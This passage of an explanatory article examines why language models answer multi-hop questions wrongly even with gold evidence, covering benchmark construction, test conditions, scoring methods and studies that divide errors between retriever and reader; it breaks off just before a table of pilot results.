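# Why language models can answer multi-hop questions wrongly even with the correct evidence

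## Multi-hop questions and the gold-evidence test

Answering a multi-hop question requires joining two or more separately stated facts, each of which counts as one hop. Researchers use such questions to test whether a language model can combine information from several documents or can only look up one statement at a time. The distinction matters in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a retriever fetches passages from a collection and a language model, called the reader, answers from them. A wrong answer can come from either component. To isolate the reader's errors, researchers often remove the retriever, give the reader exactly the passages that contain the needed facts, called the gold evidence, and count the errors that remain.

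MuSiQue, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with an answer key), contains the question "Which county does Lloyd Dane's birthplace belong to?" *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) reprints it with its two gold passages. The first describes Dane as a NASCAR driver "from Eldon, Missouri", and the second identifies Eldon as a city in Miller County. The first hop is therefore from Dane to Eldon, and the second is from Eldon to the answer, Miller County. Eldon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next, and the question never names it. Neither passage is enough alone, because the first doesn't mention a county and the second doesn't mention Dane.

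A model can go wrong in several ways. If it overlooks the passage on Dane, it cannot connect the question to Eldon. If it finds Eldon, it may stop there and give the town as its answer. It may also take a region from an unrelated passage, such as the one on the Minsk Region of Belarus that comes with the item, or ignore the passages and answer from parametric knowledge, meaning what it remembers from training. Finally, the passage says only that Dane is "from" Eldon, so a cautious reader could reasonably reply that the birthplace is missing, though most scoring schemes would mark that reply wrong.

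### Three benchmarks

Most of the research uses three benchmarks: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. All three take their passages from Wikipedia. They mark some passages as gold and add distractors, which are passages not needed to answer the question.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Origin of questions | Crowd workers, from pairs of paragraphs | Templates filled from a database | Crowd workers, from chains of simpler questions |
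| Hops | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Gold passages | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Distractors | 8 | 8 or 6 | 18 to 16 |

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the oldest of them, started from the links between Wikipedia articles. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the second article's subject can usually serve as a bridge. Crowd workers saw both opening paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both. To answer when the singer of Radiohead was born, for instance, a reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke. About a quarter of the time, workers instead saw two similar entities drawn from a list and wrote a comparison question, such as whether two rock bands come from the same country. The distractors are the paragraphs that share the most distinctive words with the question.

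In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated questions automatically instead of having people write them. They took facts from Wikidata, a database of subject-relation-object statements, and joined two statements that share an entity. For example, one statement gives the distributor of the film *La La Land* and another gives that company's founder, and a template turns the pair into a question asking who founded the film's distributor. Other questions use one of 28 logical rules (a father's father is a grandfather), a comparison, or both a bridge and a comparison. Questions of this last type, such as which of two films has the older director, need four passages. For bridge questions, a program checked that the first passage mentions the bridge entity but not the answer, and that the second mentions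 the answer. The distractors had to concern the same type of entity as the gold passages.

Neither method fully prevents shortcuts, and Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, designed their benchmark to resist them. They took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and chained two whenever the answer to one appeared as a named entity in the other. They then blanked out that entity in the second question and trained a model to answer it anyway. For the Dane item, the blanked question would be which county an unnamed place belongs to. They rejected the pair if the model could still find the answer among ten paragraphs, because a reader could then skip the first hop. Only 26.5% of second questions passed. Crowd workers rewrote the remaining chains as natural questions of two to four hops. The distractors are gold paragraphs from other questions, so their style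 and subject don't reveal that they are distractors.

Trivedi and colleagues used a short calculation to guide this design. Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes a chain of *k* steps with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, so a model that is 90% reliable per step gets at most 81% of two-hop questions and at most about 66% of four-hop questions. A model that skips to the last step succeeds with probability *r*, which does not shrink as the chain grows. They wanted *r* to be smaller than *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, so that a model would succeed more often by doing all the steps.

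### Four test conditions

The same question can reach a model in four ways, and much confusion in this literature comes from comparing scores across them.

With no passages, a model has only its memory. Zhang and colleagues tested six model configurations this way, and none exceeded 1.77% on two-hop MuSiQue questions. These scores are weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem, because most of the models replied that the question was unanswerable, and a model that declines because it has no documents may still know the fact. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, used the same condition to screen out chemistry questions that models could answer from memory, then tested on the rest.

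In the gold-only condition, the model gets only the gold passages, which are short. In the chemistry study, they average 188 tokens (words or fragments of words) each, so even a four-hop question comes with only about 750 tokens.

The third condition mixes the gold passages with distractors, which is the form in which the three benchmarks are released. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses MuSiQue this way, testing a model on all 2,417 answerable development questions with the released paragraphs. Papers label the conditions inconsistently. Many use "oracle" to mean gold-only, but in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) the oracle context contains every gold article plus 20 distractor articles.

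In the last condition, a retriever chooses the passages and may miss the gold ones. Finding them is harder in a larger collection. Yang and colleagues' system searched more than five million Wikipedia paragraphs. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) pooled only the paragraphs belonging to 500 sampled questions, at most 5,000 for HotpotQA. Two retrieved-passage scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from quite different tasks.

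In the original HotpotQA experiments, a small neural network that predates today's language models matched the answer key on 48.4% of development questions when given only the gold paragraphs, 44.4% when the gold paragraphs were mixed with distractors, and 24.7% when it had to search Wikipedia. Adding distractors lowered the score by about four points, and requiring search lowered it by about twenty more.

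### How researchers score an answer

Exact match, the strictest score, gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to an answer in the key, usually after a program has lower-cased both and removed articles and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, and recall, the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. Suppose a model answers the Dane question with "Miller County, Missouri". Unless the key lists that form as an alias, exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. The wrong answer "Dane County" would get an F1 of 0.5 because it shares the word "County" with the key.

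A third method uses a language model to judge whether the answer and the key mean the same thing. Zarrinkia and colleagues combine this with string matching. A program first looks for the key in the answer, and a small model then judges the mismatches, such as "NYC" against "New York City". A stronger model rechecked 102 of these judgments and agreed with 96.1% of them.

The choice of score changes results as much as many proposed methods do. On 500 MuSiQue questions with retrieved passages, the same Llama-3.3-70B answers scored 18.6% by exact match, 26.9% by F1 and 35.2% by the combined method. Zhang and colleagues, who report exact match, estimate that more lenient string scores would add 8 to 15 points to their MuSiQue results. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compares scores with human judgement and concludes that exact match and F1 both underestimate models. *CLEV*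 (2025) finds that exact match is nearly always right when it finds a match, but that model judges agree with people more often overall. Some of the answers that exact-match studies count as failures with gold evidence are therefore correct but worded differently.

### The retrieval gap and the gold-evidence error

The retrieval gap is a model's accuracy with gold evidence minus its accuracy with retrieved evidence on the same questions. The gold-evidence error is the share of questions the model gets wrong even with gold evidence.

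In an invented example, a retriever finds every gold passage for 70 of 100 questions, and the model answers 80% of those 70 correctly. For the other 30, at least one gold passage is missing, and the model answers 20% correctly, from memory, from partial evidence or by luck. Overall accuracy is 62%. When the same model receives the gold evidence for all 100 questions, it answers 85% correctly in both groups.

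| Number of questions | Retrieval complete (70) | Retrieval incomplete (30) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with retrieved passages | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Correct with gold evidence | 59.5 | 25.5 | 85 |
| Gain from gold evidence | 3.5 | 19.5 | 23 |
| Still wrong with gold evidence | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15 |

The retrieval gap is 23 points. Missing evidence accounts for 19.5 of these (30 questions times the 65-point difference between 85% and 20%). Distraction accounts for the other 3.5 (70 questions times a 5-point difference). In that group, the model already had every gold passage, so it gained only from the removal of the other passages. The gold-evidence error is 15 points, which better retrieval cannot reduce as long as the gold score is the best a retriever could deliver.

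This split assumes that gold accuracy is equal in the two groups, which may well not be true. A four-hop question requires more passages and more reasoning steps than a two-hop question, so the 30 questions with incomplete retrieval could also be harder to reason through. If gold accuracy were 90% in the group with complete retrieval and about 73% in the group with incomplete retrieval, the overall gold score would still be 85% and the gap still 23 points, but distraction would account for 7 of those points and missing evidence for 16. A study can avoid the assumption by reporting gold accuracy for each group separately.

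The test also depends on what counts as complete evidence. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) recommends checking that every supporting passage reached the reader before attributing an error to either component, and the 70 questions above meet that standard. Many studies use looser measures of coverage, the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains what is needed. Zarrinkia and colleagues count a question as covered if the answer string appears anywhere in the retrieved text. By that measure, the Eldon passage alone covers the Dane question, even though nothing in it links Dane to Eldon. An error caused by the retriever is then counted as a reasoning failure.

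Some published gaps are measured from a starting point other than the gold-only condition. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) finds that three mid-sized models score 14 to 17 F1 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA with passages from a simple word-matching retriever than with the full context supplied with each question. The full-context score already includes any loss from distractors, so this difference is not a retrieval gap in the sense used here.

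### Why the gold score became an upper limit

A retriever can do no better than return everything the question needs and nothing else. Gold evidence is that ideal result, so the reader's score on it should be the highest that any retriever could achieve with that reader, and any remaining errors should come from the reader. Yang and colleagues used gold inputs to estimate an upper bound in 2018. Zhang and colleagues use the same term for their gold-only condition, and *Thought-Retriever* (2026) uses the term "theoretical upper bound". The bound can be high. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), a study of question answering over long fiction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 multi-hop questions correctly from the gold chapters, so the "Reader Upper Bound" is 100%.

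The argument works only if the gold passages are complete. Gold passages are the ones used to build the question, and they may leave a step unstated, as "from Eldon" does. If a retriever found a fuller biography of Dane, that biography would help the reader more than the gold passage would.

The answer key must be correct too, because a right answer marked against a wrong key counts as a gold-evidence error. People also fall well short of a perfect score on these benchmarks. Trivedi and colleagues had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each benchmark, with distractors present, and the workers' F1 was 84.5 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. If a model scores 80 on MuSiQue, the 20 points it lost may not all be due to reasoning errors.

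Finally, the argument assumes that the model is always questioned in the same way. The gold score measures one model with one prompt, and the model usually receives all the passages at once and answers in a single attempt. A different prompt, or giving the passages in several steps, could produce a different score with the same evidence. Astaraki and colleagues point out that gold passages may fit a model's line of reasoning poorly or distract it on long chains. In their chemistry tests, a system that alternated between searching and reasoning scored higher than the gold condition.

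## How accurate models are with gold evidence

In the chemistry study by Astaraki and colleagues, models that searched for their own passages scored higher than those given the gold evidence, but a control experiment removed most of the difference. The control shows how much a score with gold evidence depends on whether the model may write out its reasoning. Studies that supply the evidence in other domains report scores from below 15% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers build the questions and what they count as evidence.

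### A benchmark built from chemistry papers

Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025) introduced the study's benchmark, ChemKGMultiHopQA, in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wanted questions that models could not answer from memory, so they took facts from ChemRxiv, where chemists post papers before peer review, instead of from Wikipedia.

A program took up to 500 words from each paper's introduction and cut them into chunks of at most 128 words. Another program picked out the names of chemicals. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the names and extracted the relations between them, such as "reacts with" or "catalyzes". These form a knowledge graph, a network of chemicals linked by the relations found in the papers. A path of three links yields a three-hop question, and each link has to come from a different text. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a question for each link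 and merged the questions into one.

In a worked example, one passage explains that carbon dioxide can lead to formic acid. Another explains that formic acid can replace the toxic carbon monoxide normally needed for carbonylation reactions, which make carboxylic acids. The question asks which process uses a substance made from carbon dioxide, "the simplest carboxylic acid with antibacterial and preservative properties", as a safe substitute. Formic acid is the bridge entity, and the answer is carbonylation reactions. However, neither passage calls formic acid the simplest carboxylic acid or mentions preservatives. That description probably comes from Wikipedia or PubChem, a public chemical database. The team attached entries from both to the graph's nodes and used them to make vague questions more specific.

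The first version of the benchmark had 971 questions. The thirteen models scored between 62.8% (GPT-4o-mini) and 84.4% (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) with gold evidence, and none exceeded 48% without passages. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) published the final version, which has 1,188 questions, under the same main title. Its average scores are lower, at 66% with gold evidence and 34% without passages.

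Accuracy did not fall with every added hop. In the first version, models did best on one-hop questions, but accuracy was roughly constant from two hops to four. In the final version, accuracy generally fell as hops were added, although it was about equal for two-hop and three-hop questions. Flawed questions may explain some of that fall. Chemists reviewed 120 questions and rated 83 perfect, 25 good and 12 poor. The poor ones tended to have more hops, and the reviewers' usual complaint was that more than one answer was valid, so even a perfect reader would probably score below 100%. The team also dropped questions that every model answered wrongly. This removes broken questions but also the hardest ones, which raises the scores.

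Khodadad and colleagues also gave the same models about a thousand chemistry-related questions from HotpotQA, with only the gold paragraphs. In the 2025 results, twelve of the thirteen models scored between 79% and 88% on HotpotQA. They averaged 84%, compared with 75% on the new questions, a difference of almost ten points. The other model, Mistral Large, scored 0.9% on HotpotQA. The most likely explanation is a problem with the format of its output, because it scored 74% on the new questions and so could clearly read chemistry passages. Including it lowers the HotpotQA average to about 78%, which makes the two benchmarks look almost equally hard.

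### Eleven models in three conditions

Astaraki and colleagues ran eleven models on 1,186 of the chemistry questions. Each model answered with no passages, with the gold passage for every hop supplied at once, and with an iterative system that searched for its own passages. GPT-5-mini judged the answers and accepted synonyms and chemical formulas. The scores below cover all the questions, including those a model could answer from memory, which the team excluded only when it analysed the failures.

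| Model | No passages (%) | Gold evidence (%) | Iterative retrieval (%) | Tokens written with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5 | 68.1 | 84.5 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 39.8 | 73.3 | 86.1 | 715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 552 |
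| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 573 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 713 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 752 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 780 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 1,184 |
| Average | 37.2 | 69.1 | 80.9 | |

The error rate with gold evidence therefore averages 31% and ranges from 26% to 46%. Every model scored higher with iterative retrieval than with gold evidence. The difference averages 15.4 points for the four models that answer directly (the first four rows) and 9.7 points for the seven reasoning models.

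### How the retrieval loop works

The iterative system first searches a chemistry collection with the original question and retrieves ten passages of about 220 words each. The model reads them and either gives its final answer or searches again. Before each new search, it writes a partial answer, which records what it has established, and then a query for the next missing fact. For the formic acid question, for example, the model might first establish that the substance is formic acid and then search for processes that use it in place of carbon monoxide.

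After each new search, the prompt contains the ten new passages, up to two of the best passages from each earlier search, the original question, and the earlier queries and partial answers. The system allows at most five searches, and by the fifth the prompt contains about 18 passages. When the model stops searching, it receives a final prompt with instructions to answer strictly from the passages and cite them.

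GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral Large often ran four or five searches regardless of the number of hops, while newer models tried to finish in one or two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early mostly on short chains. Of the questions it had missed with gold evidence and then finished after one search, it answered about 79% correctly. GPT-5 stopped after one search about equally often on chains of every length, and answered about 64% of those questions correctly.

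### Recoveries, regressions and composition failures

The average gain reflects both newly correct and newly wrong answers. Mistral Large could answer 13.8% of all questions only with the loop, but with the loop it missed about 11% that it had answered correctly from the gold passages, so its overall gain was only 2.7 points. GPT-4o could answer 27.8% only with the loop, far more than it lost.

With gold evidence, 73 questions were missed by all eleven models, compared with 21 with iterative retrieval. At least one model therefore matched the answer key on at least 52 of the 73 once it could search, so faulty keys cannot explain most of these shared failures. Questions with long chains remained the hardest, and 13 of the 21 missed with iterative retrieval had four hops.

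Regressions have several possible causes. The search can miss a fact that the gold condition would have supplied. On questions that a model could not answer from memory, average accuracy was 77.9% when the searches had touched every hop and 49.2% when they had missed at least one. The model can also keep searching for a similar but wrong group of compounds. Accuracy was 30.9% in runs where this happened and 84.8% in the others. Neither comparison establishes a cause, because harder questions make both a missed passage and a wrong answer more likely. Retrieved text can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer it knew from memory. With the loop, models gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without any passages.

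In their failure analysis, Astaraki and colleagues class 87.3% of all wrong answers as composition failures, in which the right answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text but the model gives a different, vague or muddled one. One question asked for a field of research. The passages mentioned uranium chemistry, which was the expected answer, and also actinide chemists. The model answered "actinide chemistry", the wider field that includes uranium chemistry.

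The label covers more than failures to combine facts. It applies whenever the expected answer is in the text, even if the passages for the other hops are missing, and it includes answers that are slightly too general, like the one above. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the labels. When the team counted only cases in which the searches had covered every hop, the share fell to 58.6%. Even this count can include cases where a needed fact was missing, because a hop counts as covered if any passage mentions its key entity or relation. Still, the models were clearly often wrong when the text contained the answer.

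### Letting the model reason over the gold passages

The loop gave GPT-4o both new passages and a chance to reason in writing, and the basic experiment cannot separate their effects. With gold evidence, the model wrote ten tokens on average, only enough for an answer. In the loop it wrote 449, because it had to produce queries and partial answers.

To separate them, Astaraki and colleagues added a control condition in which they supplied the same gold passages all at once, with a chain-of-thought prompt. They instructed the model to split the question into single-hop questions, look for the evidence for each, check that the quotations answer them, and only then give a final answer. They also told it not to use outside knowledge. They ran this control on three of the eleven models.

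| Model | Gold, ordinary prompt (%) | Gold, chain of thought (%) | Iterative retrieval (%) | Remaining lead of retrieval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 2.9 |

Letting GPT-4o write out a chain of thought before answering cut its gold-evidence error from 43.7% to 21.9% on the same passages. Half of its original errors therefore came from having to answer immediately rather than from a limit on its ability to use the evidence. Across the three models, chain of thought accounts for roughly four-fifths of the lead that iterative retrieval had over the ordinary gold condition.

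The result for Claude in thinking mode is perhaps the most surprising, because it already reasoned before answering. The new prompt raised its average output from 715 to 2,134 tokens and its accuracy by ten points. Its usual reasoning may have been too short for these questions, or the instruction to split the question may itself have helped, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations. A reasoning model may not perform at its best with an ordinary prompt, and the leads of 5 to 14 points for the other reasoning models in the study would probably shrink too if they had the same prompt.

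Short answers do not fully explain low scores with gold evidence, though. Mistral Large wrote only 14 tokens in this setting and still scored 72.6%, about the same as most of the reasoning models and 16 points above GPT-4o.

### What explains the last three to four points

The remaining leads correspond to 46, 36 and 34 questions out of 1,186. Astaraki and colleagues report no significance test for them. (Their published tests compare average accuracy across models in the three main conditions.) A rough check is possible from the scores alone. If two accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> came from separate samples of *n* questions, the standard error of their difference would be

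√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*].

For GPT-4o this is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 3.2 points, less than its lead of 3.9 points. The margins for the two Claude configurations are about 3.0 and 2.9 points, almost equal to their leads.

This check is probably too strict because both conditions use the same questions. A paired test, which looks only at the questions where the two conditions disagree, would usually be more sensitive and might well find all three leads significant. But a model's score can also change when it answers the same questions again, and the calculation doesn't account for that. The leads are probably real, but they are small enough that repeating the experiment would be more useful than debating them further.

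If the gains are real, the loop may have helped the models reason, or it may simply have found facts that the gold passages lack. Astaraki and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that searching in stages keeps the model's attention on a small amount of useful text. But a single search returns about 2,200 words, whereas the gold passages for a four-hop question total about 750 tokens. The loop gave the models more to read at every step, much of it irrelevant, so a smaller reading load cannot explain the gains. The staged partial answers may still help.

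There is some evidence that the gold passages lack needed facts. In the formic acid example, the question relies on a description that the gold passages don't contain. A model that follows the instruction to use no outside knowledge cannot be sure that the simplest carboxylic acid is formic acid, but a model that can search may find this fact in another passage. The retrieved passages are also longer than the original chunks, so they may include neighbouring sentences that clear up an ambiguity.

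The prompt lengths suggest the same thing. In Khodadad and colleagues' 2025 experiments, adding the gold context lengthened GPT-4o's prompt by about 1,420 tokens on average. In the later study, a question with the average number of hops, about two and a half, would come with roughly 470 tokens of gold text. One possible reason is that the earlier prompts included the Wikipedia and PubChem descriptions and the later ones did not. GPT-4o scored 68.8% with the longer prompts and 56.3% with the shorter ones, but this comparison is only suggestive because the question sets and judges differ between the studies.

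Two further experiments could show whether the loop's lead comes from reading in stages or from finding extra evidence. One would let the loop search only the gold passages, so that it could reorganise the evidence but not add to it. The other would supply every passage the loop had found all at once, with the chain-of-thought prompt. If the loop kept its lead in both, staged reading would explain it. Without such a test, the study shows only that iterative retrieval can beat one particular set of passages, not that it beats ideal evidence, which would have no gaps.

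### High gold scores on questions about novels

The same models can look far more capable on another benchmark. *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has 4,000 questions built from 83 public-domain novels, with 1,000 each for one, two, three and four hops. For each book, GPT-4o-mini suggested characters, places or objects central to the plot. The researchers took a paragraph that mentions one of them, and GPT-4o wrote a question about that paragraph. For each further hop, they added another paragraph with a shared keyword, and GPT-4o rewrote the question to draw on all the paragraphs so far.

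Seven models then answered from those source paragraphs alone, with chain-of-thought prompts, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The models averaged 93.7%, ranging from 90.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 96.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored 95.3%, 17 points higher than its chain-of-thought score on the chemistry questions. Memory cannot explain these scores, because no model got more than 7% right on a sample of the same questions without the paragraphs.

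Average accuracy barely changed with the number of hops, from 94.2% on one-hop questions to 93.2% on four-hop questions. If each hop were an independent step as hard as a one-hop question, four-hop accuracy would be about 79% (0.942 to the fourth power), according to the calculation Trivedi and colleagues used to design MuSiQue.

One explanation is that these models rarely make mistakes when they combine a few paragraphs of plain narrative. Another is that many questions don't require a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Ten undergraduates judged that about 95% of the items needed the stated number of steps. But in one published example, knights gather at dawn, ride through a wood, cross a river and repair a causeway, and the question is which of them secured the bridge. A reader with the right paragraph could answer that without the other three. In several other examples,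 the answer is a list of four details, none of which is needed to find the next. Unlike MuSiQue, *NovelHopQA* has no filter against shortcuts.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the 93.7% before they filtered the questions. They wanted the later experiments, in which models read excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, to contain only answerable questions, so they state that they discarded every question that any model missed with the source paragraphs. Such a filter would make gold accuracy 100% for these seven models by construction, so the filtered set couldn't be used to measure their errors with gold evidence. But the published counts don't match the stated rule. By those counts, the researchers removed 37 to 42 questions from each thousand, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite alone missed about 91 of the thousand one-hop questions, so some questions that a model had missed must have stayed in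 the set.

### Small models and passages that contain the answer

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports that small models fail most of the time even when given a passage that contains the answer. The main experiment used four models that are small by current standards, with 360 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Pandey first tested each model without passages to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On the questions it couldn't answer, adding a passage that contained the answer raised accuracy from zero to 14.6% for the largest model and to 12.8% and 10.0% for the next two, but left the smallest at zero.

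Pandey then used automatic rules to sort 2,588 wrong answers by type. The most common type was text with no meaningful connection to the passage, which made up 61% of the largest model's failures and all of the smallest model's. Refusals were the largest model's second most common failure, at 24%. Correct answers that exact match had rejected for their wording accounted for only 7% to 8%.

These figures are weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning. Half of the 1,000 original questions come from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, which is single-hop, and the failure counts combine the two. More importantly, Pandey's "oracle" passage is any passage that contains the answer string. For a two-hop question, such a passage may lack the other fact needed, as the Eldon passage does for the question about Lloyd Dane.

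A passage that contains the answer string may also be unrelated to the question. Pandey took the passages from an effectively random sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, so only about 2% of the articles behind the questions should be in it. Yet Pandey found a passage with the answer string for 75.6% of the questions. Some of these passages will state the needed fact even though they come from other articles, but many probably mention the answer only in passing. Pandey acknowledges that some do. When Pandey removed the lowest-scoring 15% of passages, accuracy changed by at most a point, but this test would not show it if much more than 15% of the passages were irrelevant.

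In one of the published failures, a model replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. Pandey counts this as a failure because the passage contains the name Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the refusal was correct if the passage doesn't mention the musical.

Another result from the study is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the passage's quality. Of the questions the largest model had already answered correctly from memory, it got 41.6% wrong when given an oracle passage. The smaller models got an even larger share wrong. In a separate test with ordinary retrieved passages, telling the 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore unhelpful text made almost no difference. Added text evidently distracts small models easily, but the study didn't measure how well they combine complete gold evidence.

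### Which tests are nearly solved

Several tests leave little room for improvement once the model has complete evidence. The best model on *NovelHopQA* already scored above 96% in 2025, and *Narrative World Model* reports a perfect score with gold evidence.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses much harder questions to test research agents, which are systems that search repeatedly for obscure facts. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions with a simple word-matching retriever and 93.5% with all the relevant documents in the prompt. Questions that are very hard to research can therefore be fairly easy to answer from the relevant documents, even for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The smaller Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%, and 50 of its errors occurred because the documents were too long for its prompt.

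The best published scores on the chemistry benchmark with gold evidence are 73.9% with an ordinary prompt and 83.2% with a chain of thought. The highest score in any condition is 87.7%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with iterative retrieval. The true shortfall may be smaller than these scores suggest. If the chemists' sample is representative, about one question in ten is poor, and a score around 90% may be close to the best that the benchmark can measure. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their errors are poor evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, though they are still good evidence of how prompts and passages affect a score.

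Results for newer models come mostly from related tasks. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on long visual documents, and they scored 2.3 to 4.8 points higher with only the gold pages than with the whole document. In the fact-checking experiments in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 87.3% of 63 claims correctly with gold evidence and 81.0% from the claim alone. That is a difference of only about four claims, so most of the gold score could have come from memory.

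Long chains still reduce accuracy when a model has to gather the facts itself. In *VAKRA* (2026), models answer questions by calling a series of software tools, each using the output of the one before. Every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew longer. These losses are not gold-evidence errors, because a model can also fail by choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong settings. They may be closer to what users experience, since deployed systems don't receive the gold passages.

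## Dividing errors between the retriever and the reader

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether retrieval or reasoning is the main bottleneck. Zarrinkia and colleagues conclude that it is reasoning, because most of their reader's errors occurred when the retrieved text contained the answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* argues that it is retrieval, because models did much better when given the articles that a retriever would otherwise have had to find. The results are compatible because the studies define coverage differently, give their readers different amounts of text and test readers of very different strength. Each of these choices changes how the errors divide between retriever and reader.

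### Errors made with the answer in the text

Zarrinkia and colleagues tested KET-RAG, which builds a knowledge graph from a document collection and retrieves from both the graph and the original passages. It gives the reader about 10,000 tokens per question, including passages, summaries, and descriptions of entities and relations. The reader in the main analysis was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers classed every wrong answer as a reasoning failure if the correct answer string appeared anywhere in the text given to the reader.

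| Llama 3.1 8B, 500 questions per benchmark | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the answer in the text | 454 | 405 | 386 |
| Wrong answers to those questions | 138 | 275 | 280 |
| All wrong answers | 165 | 343 | 382 |
| Share classed as reasoning failures (%) | 84 | 80 | 73 |
| Abstentions | 61 | 230 | 260 |

On MuSiQue, the model answered 27.5% of the 386 covered questions correctly. The roughly 280 it got wrong make up 73% of its 382 errors.

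The paper's abstract reports the range of 73% to 84% alongside accuracies of 35% to 78%, but those accuracies are for a larger reader, Llama 3.3 70B. The published scores imply that reasoning failures made up 71% to 77% of the larger model's errors, and 67% to 81% of the 8B model's errors with LightRAG, another graph-based retriever. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one retriever or one size of Llama.

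The division of errors between the retriever and the reader depends on how researchers treat abstentions. The 8B model replied "I don't know" to 260 of the MuSiQue questions (52%), and these replies count as errors. Only 102 of its 382 errors fell on questions whose evidence lacked the answer string, so at least 158 of the other 280, the supposed reasoning failures, were abstentions. Some of these may reflect a failure to connect the facts, but others may have been correct replies to incomplete evidence. A prompt that made the model break each question into steps cut abstentions to 20.6% but raised accuracy by only 5.2 points, which suggests that most of the new answers were wrong.

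The answer string can also appear by chance. "No", a possible answer to a comparison question, will turn up in almost any text of 10,000 tokens. Zarrinkia and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, which requires every entity on the path to the answer to appear in the text. Coverage fell from 77.2% to 69.4% on MuSiQue and from 81.0% to 66.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 90.8% to 88.2% on HotpotQA. The share of the 8B model's errors attributed to reasoning fell to 64% on MuSiQue, 58% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 79% on HotpotQA. For the 70B model on 2WikiMultiHopQA it fell to 47%, which makes retrieval the more common cause of error there.

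A retriever that found only the passage on Eldon for the question about Lloyd Dane would pass even this check, because that passage names both entities on the path, Eldon and Miller County.

### Errors that disappear with the right articles

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measures the retriever's share of the errors by giving the model the evidence and counting the errors that remain. Its main comparison uses MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark built on 609 news articles. Each answerable question draws on two to four facts from different articles. The paper also introduces evidence-based generation, in which the model must return its answer and the numbers of all the lines that support it. A program scores the answer and the citations separately, then checks whether both are correct.

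In one condition, the model received every gold article plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens. In the other, a retriever searched all 609 articles, split into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens, and gave the model between 4 and 200 of those passages. Because the retriever searched a larger pool, the difference between the two scores combines the difficulty of finding the right articles in the whole collection with that of picking the right passages within them. The team warns against treating it as a direct comparison of retrieval and long-context reading.

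Three proprietary models answered a pilot set of 50 questions. The accuracies below are for answers given with citations.

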